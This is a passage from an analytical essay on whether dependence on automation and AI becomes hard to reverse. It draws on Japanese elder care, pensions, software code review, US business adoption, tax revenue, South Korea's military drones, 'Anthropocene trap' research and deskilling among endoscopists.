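The nursing-home research does not show that this has happened in care. Wright saw robots make some tasks less skilled, whereas Lee and colleagues found that staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. Neither finding measures how many people Japan trains. Japanese law also limits how far a home can replace people with robots, however capable, by requiring at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents.

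Pensions could make a country rely on automation even if its factories and nursing homes did not. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensions. If workers pay 20% of their wages and there are 55 pensioners for every 100 workers, the average pension is 20 / 0.55, or about 36% of the average wage. With 80 pensioners, it is 25%. These are roughly Japan's ratios for 2024 and 2054. To keep pensions at the same purchasing power, wages would have to rise by about 45% over those 30 years, or about 1.3% a year.

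Automation could provide much of the growth that pensions depend on, which would give pensioners a strong interest in keeping it. But contributions come from wages, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing reduced labour's share of income in the industries that are easiest to automate. Italy increases workers' pension accounts in line with GDP, which includes what machines produce, whereas Latvia and Poland use the total paid in wages. None of the formulas the OECD describes links pensions directly to automated output. For now, a country could use fewer robots without breaking its pension rules, but if output and wages grew more slowly as a result, so would its pensions.

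### Alternatives in Japan

Whether a country can reverse automation depends on what else it can do about the shortage of workers. Japan had about 57,000 foreign care workers in 2023, less than 3% of all care workers there, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It would have to add about 34,000 a year until 2040 to fill the gap of 570,000 with immigrants alone, and they would have to stay. Eggleston and colleagues report that many of the foreign nurses who passed Japan's national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left because of the language, the workplace culture or the working conditions.

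People could also retire later. Counting the 7 million or so people in Japan aged 65 to 69 as working age would reduce the dependency ratio from 55 to about 40. But around half of them already have jobs, compared with an OECD average of 26%, so Japan already has much of the benefit. Few people in their late sixties can lift adults all day, although a lifting machine might let some care workers stay in the job longer.

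Higher pay may have more potential. In 2017 care workers in Japan earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. The government sets nursing homes' prices, so they can't charge more to raise wages. If Japan's roughly two million care workers each worked 1,500 hours a year, paying them an extra 200 yen an hour would cost 600 billion yen a year, about 5% of what the country's long-term care insurance spends.

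Better pay for care workers would mostly attract people from other jobs, leaving shops and warehouses short of staff. But these are easier to automate than nursing homes, so Japan could use more machines overall and still depend less on them to look after people.

On these numbers, no single alternative seems likely to close the gap, but a combination might. Vogt and Koenig note that many care homes already combine several approaches, including foreign recruits, older workers and robots. Wright suggests that robots could make it easier to employ migrants by reducing the need for fluent Japanese, though he fears this would make care jobs more precarious and less valued.

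### Machines that lift and systems that decide

People can depend on a simple machine without losing command of it. If a care home's lifting robot breaks, the staff notice at once, and two of them can lift the resident. This requires enough staff on the shift, but they don't have to understand software or question a machine's decision.

A monitor has more influence, because it affects which residents the staff visit. In a Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. In a hypothetical home with 60 residents, staff check everyone every two hours at night, taking five minutes each. Each round takes 300 minutes of work, so finishing it in two hours requires the equivalent of two and a half people. With monitors, staff might answer only 12 alarms in that time, which one person can do. If the home then keeps only one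 person on at night and the monitors fail, that person can check just 24 of the 60 residents every two hours. The home now depends on the monitors, mainly because it reduced its night staffing to suit them.

Systems that decide what care people receive are harder to keep under human command. In Japan, a computer turns an assessment of a person's abilities into a provisional level of need, and a panel of health and welfare professionals then confirms or changes that level. In 2016, by contrast, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, and nurses who had previously used their own judgement could no longer adjust the result. Many people lost hours of care. Some sued, and in 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the system.

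Arkansas could stop using its automated system because it still had nurses who knew how to assess people. A country with too few care workers has more reason to buy such a system, and will find it harder to spare the people who could check its decisions or take over from it.

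## Do competition and public finance make AI hard to give up?

A firm can hand work to AI even when it has plenty of workers, because a competitor might do so first. The firm saves money immediately, while much of the harm, such as a shrinking supply of skilled people, falls on the whole industry. All the firms could then end up with more automation than any of them wanted. A government could prevent this with rules that bind every firm, but it has less reason to do so if AI companies come to provide a large part of its tax revenue.

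### Private gains and shared losses

Firms hire experienced people from one another, so a firm that trains a beginner may be training a rival's future expert. Suppose each of ten firms can save 5 a year by giving beginners' work to AI and training nobody. Each firm that does this costs the industry 8 in lost skill, spread equally over all ten. The firm bears only 0.8 of that loss itself, so it gains 4.2 by doing so, whatever the others do. But if all ten stop training, each saves 5 and loses 8, leaving it 3 worse off.

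*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies similar reasoning to checking AI answers. Some people test every answer against their own reasoning, and others accept answers by default. Checking takes time and knowledge, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so people who care most about speed tend to stop checking. Once most people have stopped, careful users fall behind and have to stop too, which Hila calls delegation lock-in.

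To express this, Hila changes Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which each adopter adds a fixed amount to a technology's value. When n others already delegate, delegating is worth

U(n) = P(n) / C + r·n

P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort of getting them, and r is what every other user adds by working the same way. Hila writes that quality may rise at first but falls beyond some threshold, as errors spread and people become worse at catching them. In the paper's simpler formal condition, quality falls from the first adopter.

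In an invented example of the equation, a firm has 100 rivals. Careful checking gives a quality of 18 for an effort of 2, so it is worth 18/2 = 9. Delegating takes an effort of only 1. Each rival that works the same way adds 0.02.

| Rivals that delegate | Quality of delegated work | Value of delegating | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 14 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

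Delegating is always the better choice for each firm, so they all delegate and end up with 10 instead of 11. Their customers do much worse, because the quality of the work falls from 18 to 8.

In the last row, 2 of the 10 comes from working like everyone else. Without that, delegating would be worth 8 and the firm would go back to checking. The lock-in therefore depends on r, which Hila's purely theoretical paper doesn't estimate. But the equation treats effort as fixed, although checking should become harder as skilled people become scarce. If the effort of checking rose from 2 to 3, checking would be worth 6, and firms would keep delegating even if r were zero.

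Hila thinks people can avoid this outcome. A minority who insist on checking may hold out, especially in small groups that discuss how to use AI. Institutions can also require audits and records of where work came from, and fine firms that ignore these rules. Countries in an arms race have no authority above them that could do the same. In the example, a fine of slightly more than 1 would keep every firm checking if it were imposed before any firm delegated. If 40 rivals were already delegating, the fine would have to exceed 4.6.

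### Code review at one company

Software is a good place to look for this effect because programmers keep detailed records of who checked what. They usually propose a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The study's main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month.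 Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

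Reviewers were not doing less work, however. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the percentages apply to those dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Here, one solution created the need for the next. AI produced more code than people could review, so the company used AI to review it. AI review removed a limit on how much code developers could add. Towards the end of the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

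He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures can miss security holes and poor design that cause trouble years later. The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on spending and a lot of new code. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in newer code but about 12% in older code, where it could have been due to chance.

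The company could still stop using AI to write and review code. It would probably return to roughly its pace of early 2025, which its reviewers could handle. Stopping only the AI review would be much harder. In either case, the company would still have all the code that no second person had read, and somebody would have to understand that code before changing it by hand. The longer the company waits, the more of this code it will have.

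Public projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 collections of open-source code from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no detectable AI involvement, a share that barely changed over time. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, although the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so this group was already less careful than others.

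### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that writing far more code leads to a much smaller increase in released software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of changes, but worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

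The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and decide when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the later stages. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, their kind of model gives

output = (½·a⁻³ + ½·h⁻³)^(−1/3)

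where a is the amount of code and h is the human effort that follows. The 3 comes from the elasticity, as (1 − 0.25) / 0.25. If a and h are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling the human effort as well raises it to 2.

When the human stages of software work limit output, a firm that refuses AI falls behind by much less than the coding figures suggest, so it is under less pressure to adopt AI. But once a firm has adopted AI and has more code than it can use, it gains most by automating the human stages too, which adds to the pressure to extend AI. The company in He and colleagues' paper did this.

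Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study does not cover most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where the gains could be larger.

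### AI use among American firms

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. In the results compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% of firms with employees said yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% did in early October 2026. The bureau then changed its question to ask about "Super Intelligence", a change that *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces to an executive order. The figure was 25.0% at the start of November, so the new wording seems to have made little difference. In Willison's averages for the months up to October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five.

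The figure is higher in payment records. Inc. Russia reports that 56.8% of the 85,000 American companies tracked by the payments firm Ramp paid for AI in October 2026, though Ramp's customers are more digital than most companies. The typical company spent $16.32 per employee a month, while the typical company in the top 1% spent $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the companies provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group.

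Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, and that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. It found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully built it into their core operations.

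The evidence on profits is weaker, because much of it consists of owners' opinions. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% of small businesses called the financial effect of AI positive, 22% mixed and 7.5% negative, while 27% had seen none. In the Census Bureau paper, firms that use AI more widely also do better commercially. AI may have helped them, or successful firms may have more money to spend on it.

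Competition has not so far ruined firms that do without AI, although Ellul expected it to ruin anyone who turned down a more efficient method. About three quarters of American firms do not report using AI and are still in business. The pressure to adopt it appears much stronger for very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where half or more use it. That pressure could also grow quickly elsewhere, because adoption rose by more than 7 percentage points in under a year.

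These figures measure how many firms use AI, not how much they would suffer without it. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports a survey in which 78% of small businesses that use AI said limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The US Chamber of Commerce, which published the survey, represents businesses and has an interest in that answer. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements could probably go back to writing its own within a week.

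### The "intelligence curse"

Governments also have a financial interest in AI. Most tax people's wages and spending, so they have a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove this incentive. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. They would no longer recover what they spend on schools and hospitals through taxes, and people who earned nothing would have little bargaining power.

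Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse". Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth. *Gradual Disempowerment* also compares AI with oil revenue, which frees rulers from bargaining with taxpayers. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

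However, oil income does not determine how a government treats its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that such a threat would help much against a government with AI surveillance.

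Readers on the discussion site LessWrong raised other objections. One doubted the standard account of the resource curse and pointed out that Norway and the Congo, which are often compared, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. The reply cited research by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that the way a state raises money shapes its institutions. Her research supports the general idea, but it cannot show how large the effect of AI would be.

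Another reader thought that economic incentives work too slowly to matter, and that people would more likely lose power through AI-enabled coups, lobbying or propaganda. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, but that propaganda is a different problem, which the essays mention only in passing. The link to coups and lobbying is plausible, but it makes the intelligence curse one cause among several.

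Location is another reason the comparison with oil fails. An oil company has to drill where the oil is, so the local government can tax it. An AI company can sell to a country from abroad, and most countries have no leading AI company. These countries could lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI profits. Their governments would then be short of money and would still need whatever their citizens could pay.

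### What a shutdown would cost a treasury

A government that depends on revenue from AI could also find it harder to stop AI. In this example, all the numbers are invented, and the government taxes every kind of income at 30%.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 700 | 400 |
| AI profits | 20 | 500 |
| Other profits | 280 | 300 |
| Total tax revenue | 300 | 360 |
| Tax revenue from AI | 6 | 150 |
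| Share of revenue from AI | 2% | 42% |

Before the shift, shutting down AI would cost the treasury 6, which it could cover with a small tax rise. Afterwards it would cost 150 at first. Some people would then return to the work AI had been doing. If they regained half of the 300 in lost wages, the treasury would recover 45 and still be short by 105, or 29% of its revenue. If they regained all of it, the gap would be 60. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether people can still do the work and how soon they can start. It would be higher if other firms also relied on AI and lost profits.

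The government would still have the legal authority and technical means to stop AI, but it could no longer bear the consequences of doing so. Hila also expects the government to impose audits and penalties on firms, but any rule that reduced AI profits would now reduce the government's own income.

A lower tax on AI would reduce this dependence but leave the government with less money. If it taxed AI profits at 15% and everything else at 30%, AI would provide 26% of revenue. Total revenue would be 285, less than before the shift, even though the country's income had grown by a fifth. Ministers would then be tempted to raise the tax on AI, which would make the treasury more dependent on AI profits.

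Norway limits this problem with oil by paying its oil revenue into a fund and spending only a small part of the fund each year. A government that saved 50 of its 150 in annual AI revenue would have 500 after ten years, before any investment returns. That would cover a gap of 105 a year for nearly five years while people went back to work. But the fund would have to avoid shares in AI companies, which would lose most of their value in a shutdown.

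## Do the four pressures reinforce one another?

Shortages of energy, security, workers and income each give people a reason to automate, but people have mostly kept some way of changing course. Texas could refuse to connect new data centres, and a Japanese nursing home could stop using its robots. The ratchet argument therefore often relies on the further claim that the four pressures together lock people into a dependence on automation that no single pressure would create.

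The four pressures could reinforce one another because automation in one area increases the need for it in another. They could also do so because all four areas come to rely on the same system, which nobody can then shut down for one purpose without shutting it down for the rest.

### South Korea's shrinking army

South Korea has very few births and a hostile neighbour, so it is a good test of whether ageing adds to the pressure on defence. It drafts young men, and the journalist 송 (2026) reports in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* that 332,000 men aged 20 were available for service in 2019 and 257,000 in 2022. The defence ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and only 120,000 in 2043, a fall of 64% in 24 years. Fewer still will become conscripts, because some men fail the medical examination, do another kind of service or become officers.

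The 2043 figure is firmer than most forecasts because the men it covers have already been born. South Korea recorded about 230,000 births in 2023, and roughly half of the babies were boys.

The ministry wants machines to do part of the missing soldiers' work. It plans to have about 30 times as many drones in 2040 as it has now, though it has not published either number. It also hopes to cut the force that guards the border fence from about 22,000 soldiers to 6,000 by around 2040. AI would look for signs of an intruder, and mobile troops would respond. The army will review each stage of the cut before starting the next.

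This army would still need many people, since the total defence workforce, including civilians and standing reservists, would shrink only from about 560,000 to 500,000. It would also need more career soldiers. Conscripts now make up 60% of active troops, but the ministry wants officers and sergeants to make up 63% by 2040, which means 23,000 more career soldiers in every 100,000 troops. The army would need people to operate and repair drones, analyse sensor data, and protect networks from jamming and hacking. Unlike conscripts, these technicians have to be persuaded to stay, and companies want to hire them from the same small generation. Automating the army could therefore leave firms shorter of skilled workers and push them to automate too. That last step is plausible, but so far it is based on plans rather than measurements.

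Ageing is also only part of the reason for the drones. The Straits Times' *South Korea to train 500,000 ‘drone warriors’ to counter North Korea* reports that the military plans to produce 110,000 of them by 2029. The article mentions demographic decline, but emphasises North Korea's own drones and the lessons both Koreas have drawn from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East more. South Korea would probably buy attack drones even if it had plenty of young men. The cut in border guards is better evidence that ageing matters, because an army with enough recruits would have less reason to cut them.

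The government could instead lengthen military service or draft women, as Norway does. Army conscripts serve for 18 months, so if all 120,000 men available in 2043 served, the forces would have 180,000 conscripts at any one time. Extending service to 24 months would raise that to 240,000. Both measures would be unpopular, so drones are an easier choice for an elected government.

Reversing the cut could get harder, though. If the army finds that the sensors don't work well enough, refilling the other 16,000 posts with conscripts would take about 10,700 extra recruits a year. That is 3% of the men who turned 20 in 2019, but 9% of those who will do so in 2043. The share needed would nearly triple because the population is ageing, however many sensors the army had bought.

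Civilians have kept some command over South Korea's military drones. In June 2026 a court sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol to 30 years in prison over a drone incursion into North Korea, which prosecutors said he had meant to use to justify martial law. The new government dismantled the military's drone command and decided to leave operations to individual units, while planning to buy many more drones.

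The ministry also wants to use only Korean parts, because it considers Chinese ones a security risk, and it wants the military to buy enough drones to build up a domestic industry. If this works, companies and their employees will have an interest in further orders, much as pipeline owners have an interest in fossil fuels. But refusing Chinese parts could make drones more expensive and slow the programme down.

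### Other links

The evidence for other links is uneven. In the table, "reinforcing" and "balancing" describe the effect on automation in the second area.

| Direction | Mechanism | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing → security | Armies short of recruits replace guards with machines | Reinforcing | Moderate: South Korea's plans fit, but rivalry explains much of the drone buying |
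| Security → ageing | Armies compete with other employers for a small generation of workers | Reinforcing | Weak: an inference from plans |
| Security → economy | Military orders build an industry that then looks for more work | Reinforcing | Weak for drones, though war did this for BASF's chemical business |
| Ageing → economy | Ageing countries develop better robots and export them | Reinforcing | Moderate: Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of countries |
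| Economy → energy | AI data centres use more power and make the grid harder to balance | Reinforcing | Strong for the extra demand, weak for the idea that grids then need AI |
| Economy → security | Commercial AI helps attackers find flaws, so defenders automate | Reinforcing | Moderate: tests show fast progress, mostly in simulated settings |
| Energy → security | A more connected grid is easier to attack and needs faster defences | Reinforcing | Moderate for internet connections, weak for AI |
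| Security → energy | Governments back power supplies for AI to keep up with rivals | Reinforcing | Weak: a common political argument with no measured effect |
| Energy → economy | Power shortages delay data centres | Balancing | Strong for delays, weak for any lasting limit |
| Security → economy | Fear of misuse leads developers or governments to restrict AI | Balancing | Moderate: Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview |
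| Economy → ageing | Automated shops and warehouses free workers for care | Balancing | Weak: it depends on better pay for care |

This section omits links between energy and ageing because there is little to say about them. Utilities may replace some retiring grid engineers with software, but that is a guess.

The four pressures form a reinforcing loop only if a change in one has effects that eventually strengthen that same change. Few of the links between them have good evidence in both directions. The best-documented pair limits growth, since data centres increase the demand for power and a shortage of power then delays data centres. This limit is only partial, because the Texas pause exempts data centres that generate their own power.

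Security fears do not reliably slow the use of AI either. The fear that led Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview restricted AI for most people but increased its use among defenders.

### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the links could matter. Suppose any increase in automation in one of the four areas leads to a further increase of 0.3 times its size in the same area and 0.1 times its size in each of the other three.

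If something raises automation by 10 units in all four areas at once, each area gains 6 more in the next round: 3 from its own increase and 1 from each of the other three. Each round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before (3.6, then 2.16, and so on), so the total increase in each area is 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25. Feedback within and between the areas multiplies the original increase by 2.5. Without the links between areas, the total would be 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3.

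The result is very sensitive to the strength of the links:

| Passed to each other area | Size of each round compared with the last | Original change multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | No finite limit |

At 0.25, each round is larger than the last, so growth in the model never stops. Real automation would eventually run short of electricity, money or tasks to take over. Balancing links can also make growth in the model level off. If every area passed on 0.25 to each of the others but also restrained each by 0.05, the net figure would be 0.20 and the multiplier would be 10.

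A change that starts in one area mostly stays there. With links of 0.1, a rise of 10 caused by ageing alone becomes 15.6 in that area and 3.1 in each of the other three. Nobody has measured the real links, and a rough guess isn't accurate enough because, as the table shows, an error of 0.05 can be the difference between a tenfold increase and an unlimited one.

### Why amplification is not a ratchet

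The example shows only amplification. If the original cause disappears, the same arithmetic applies in reverse, and automation falls by 25 to its starting level. A ratchet also requires that automation be harder to reduce than to increase.

If people have scrapped their old equipment and lost some of their skills by the time the cause disappears, each round of decline might be only 0.2 times the one before, instead of 0.6. Automation would then fall by 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5, and half of the increase would remain. The American farms that bought harvesters when they lost their Mexican workers may be a small example. Going back can also be hard without any links between areas, as in the Dutch peatlands.

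The four pressures could also create lock-in together that none would create alone, even without making one another worse. Suppose a country's grid, army, care homes and most of its firms all use AI from the same few suppliers. Giving up AI in each area would cause 10 units of disruption, and voters would accept 30 in total. The country could give up AI in any three areas, but a complete shutdown would cause 40 units, so it keeps using AI. This kind of lock-in is easier to prevent than a feedback loop. If a country keeps the systems separate, for example by running care-home robots and army systems in different data centres, it can give them up one at a time and recover in between.

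### The study of "Anthropocene traps"

Some researchers use the word "polycrisis" for several global crises that make one another worse. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023) says the term has so far been a buzzword and calls for research into the mechanisms that connect the crises. Later that year, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues published a map of such connections in *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2023). The map includes both infrastructure and automation.

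They borrow the idea of an evolutionary trap from biology. A seabird that swallows floating plastic is following an instinct that used to lead it to food. They argue that practices that once helped people can likewise become harmful across the world and hard to give up. They call these Anthropocene traps, after the period in which people have come to shape the whole planet.

Researchers identified the traps at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. First, 28 of the centre's employees named 61 processes in a questionnaire about what drives the modern world. After four seminars on evolution, ten of the paper's co-authors proposed traps in writing, and the proposals were cut and combined in two half-day workshops. A trap had to have grown out of something useful, either show signs of global harm or give researchers reason to expect it, and have a mechanism that makes escape harder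 once it starts to work. Fourteen traps met these conditions, among them overconsumption, misinformation and short-termism.

In their account, a trap develops in four phases. People adopt something new and then come to rely on it around the world. Distance and complexity then hide the warning signs ("masking"), and finally people become trapped. Their example is antibiotics, which hospitals and farms now rely on while resistance spreads.

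Infrastructure lock-in, one of the 14 traps, is close to Unruh's carbon lock-in. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues use fossil fuel infrastructure to assess it and place it between masking and trapping. They call its trend mixed because renewable energy has become cheaper while investment in fossil fuels continues.

They use "technological autonomy" to mean the risk that reliance on automation backfires when the machines stop serving human needs. In 2023, judging by AI and robotics, they considered it a growing trap but placed it no further than the masking stage, so by their own assessment it had not yet closed. They expect it to close through permanence, meaning that a technology rarely disappears once invented. That is a weak reason to expect dependence, because governments have banned most uses of DDT and leaded petrol even though chemists still know how to make both.

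They also use the term "ratchet effect", but for something close to Ellul's law, that each generation inherits more technologies to combine and improve. Knowledge can accumulate this way while people stay free to stop using any particular machine.

### What the scores can show

The fourteen traps make 182 pairs, counting the effect of A on B separately from the effect of B on A. Three of the authors rated every pair on a five-point scale from dampening to amplifying, and asked colleagues to help settle disagreements. They found an effect in 48% of the pairs, nearly always amplifying. Technological autonomy amplified eight other traps. Only international division, short-termism and overconsumption amplified as many.

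The paper reports 87 effects, but its counts of 83 amplifying and 6 dampening add up to 89. Counts of 81 and 6 fit the percentages in its summary, which are 45% and 3% of all pairs. They also fit the 93% and 7% of the effects given in Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a web guide to the study. The error is too small to change the result.

Globaia also lists the strongest links of each trap. Technological autonomy mainly worsens the danger from weapons that could end civilisation, the division between countries and the loss of local ties. Short-termism and overconsumption worsen infrastructure lock-in, which in turn worsens the damage to the environment. The strongest links don't include one between technological autonomy and infrastructure lock-in, which is the link the argument about the four pressures depends on most.

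Scores like these are useful for deciding what to study, but they are weak evidence of causation because they record the beliefs of three well-informed people who had also helped choose the traps. The list contains only problems, so it leaves out things that could restrain them, such as a court, a trade union or a shortage of transformers. That alone would tend to produce many amplifying links and few dampening ones. The middle of the scale also combines "neutral" with "uncertain", so a pair that nobody understands looks the same as a pair with no connection.

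The scale, from "likely amplifying" to "amplifying", measures how sure the raters were, not how strong the effect is. The scores are therefore compatible with either a mild effect or a runaway one. With 81 amplifying and 6 dampening links, each trap receives on average about 5.4 more amplifying links than dampening ones. Assuming the links are evenly spread and equally strong, they multiply an initial change by about 1.4 if each passes on 5% of it, but the change grows without limit if each passes on 20%. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step and invite others to examine it.

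### Later work on the traps

In *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026) considered 23 abilities that help societies cope or change, such as learning from crises. They found that many of these abilities and the traps can weaken each other. According to Globaia's summary, four of the abilities counter infrastructure lock-in, but only one, choosing carefully which innovations to support, counters technological autonomy.

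This finding again depends on the researchers' own judgement. They took their list of abilities from earlier work on how communities manage their natural surroundings, so it could easily miss things that help people control software, such as audits, liability laws and practice in working by hand.

Records of actual events provide a more independent check. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, examined how often different kinds of shock occurred together between 1970 and 2019. This became more common until 2000, especially for conflict, climate and technological disruption, then levelled off or declined in every region. The later trend counts against the idea that crises have increasingly reinforced one another.

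It is less informative about dependence, which grows slowly and can do so even as shocks become rarer, as happens behind a levee. The records also end in 2019, before the pandemic and the current boom in AI.

Researchers could compare countries to test more directly whether the four pressures reinforce one another. Suppose a young, peaceful country has 10 robots per thousand workers, an ageing, peaceful one has 20, and a young one with a dangerous neighbour has 15. If the effects of ageing and a dangerous neighbour simply add up, a country with both should have about 25. If it has 40, and its wealth and industries don't explain the difference, the two pressures probably reinforce each other. To test for a ratchet, researchers would then need to find countries where one of the pressures later eased and check whether people went back to doing the work themselves.

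## Can people regain skills they have handed over?

Whether people go back to doing a job themselves depends partly on whether they still can. Writers who expect people to lose command of the automated systems they depend on assume that unused skills fade and return too slowly to help. Researchers have measured some of this decline but hardly any recovery, so the boldest claims about recovery come from mathematical models.

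### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate whatever they can in a plant and leave the rest to its operators. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This kind of skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. The expert will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

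Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. An operator also needs a feel for what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching for emergencies is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking for rare events for more than about half an hour.

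The first automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge was also concerned that their successors would never learn those skills. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely get to practise on the job. Her paper contains few measurements, but later studies have tested parts of the argument.

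### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI before and after their clinics began to use it routinely. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it, which would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000.

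The patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without AI may have differed from the earlier patients. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof.

A hospital might also accept the loss. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that had both this 14.4-point gain with AI and the 6-point loss without it would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in at least 30% of examinations. Its patients would be better off on average, but they would depend more on the software.

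Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to measuring recovery. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across:

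| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before, but the estimates are rough. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error puts the final rate between about 23% and 31%, so there could still have been a loss almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also lasted long enough for them to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss.

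Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found a temporary effect, because its doctors were still using AI with some patients while working without it on others. That may be right, but the Norwegian trial never tested doctors without AI during the AI phase, so it cannot show that they lost a skill and regained it. The experienced doctors did not find more polyps with AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

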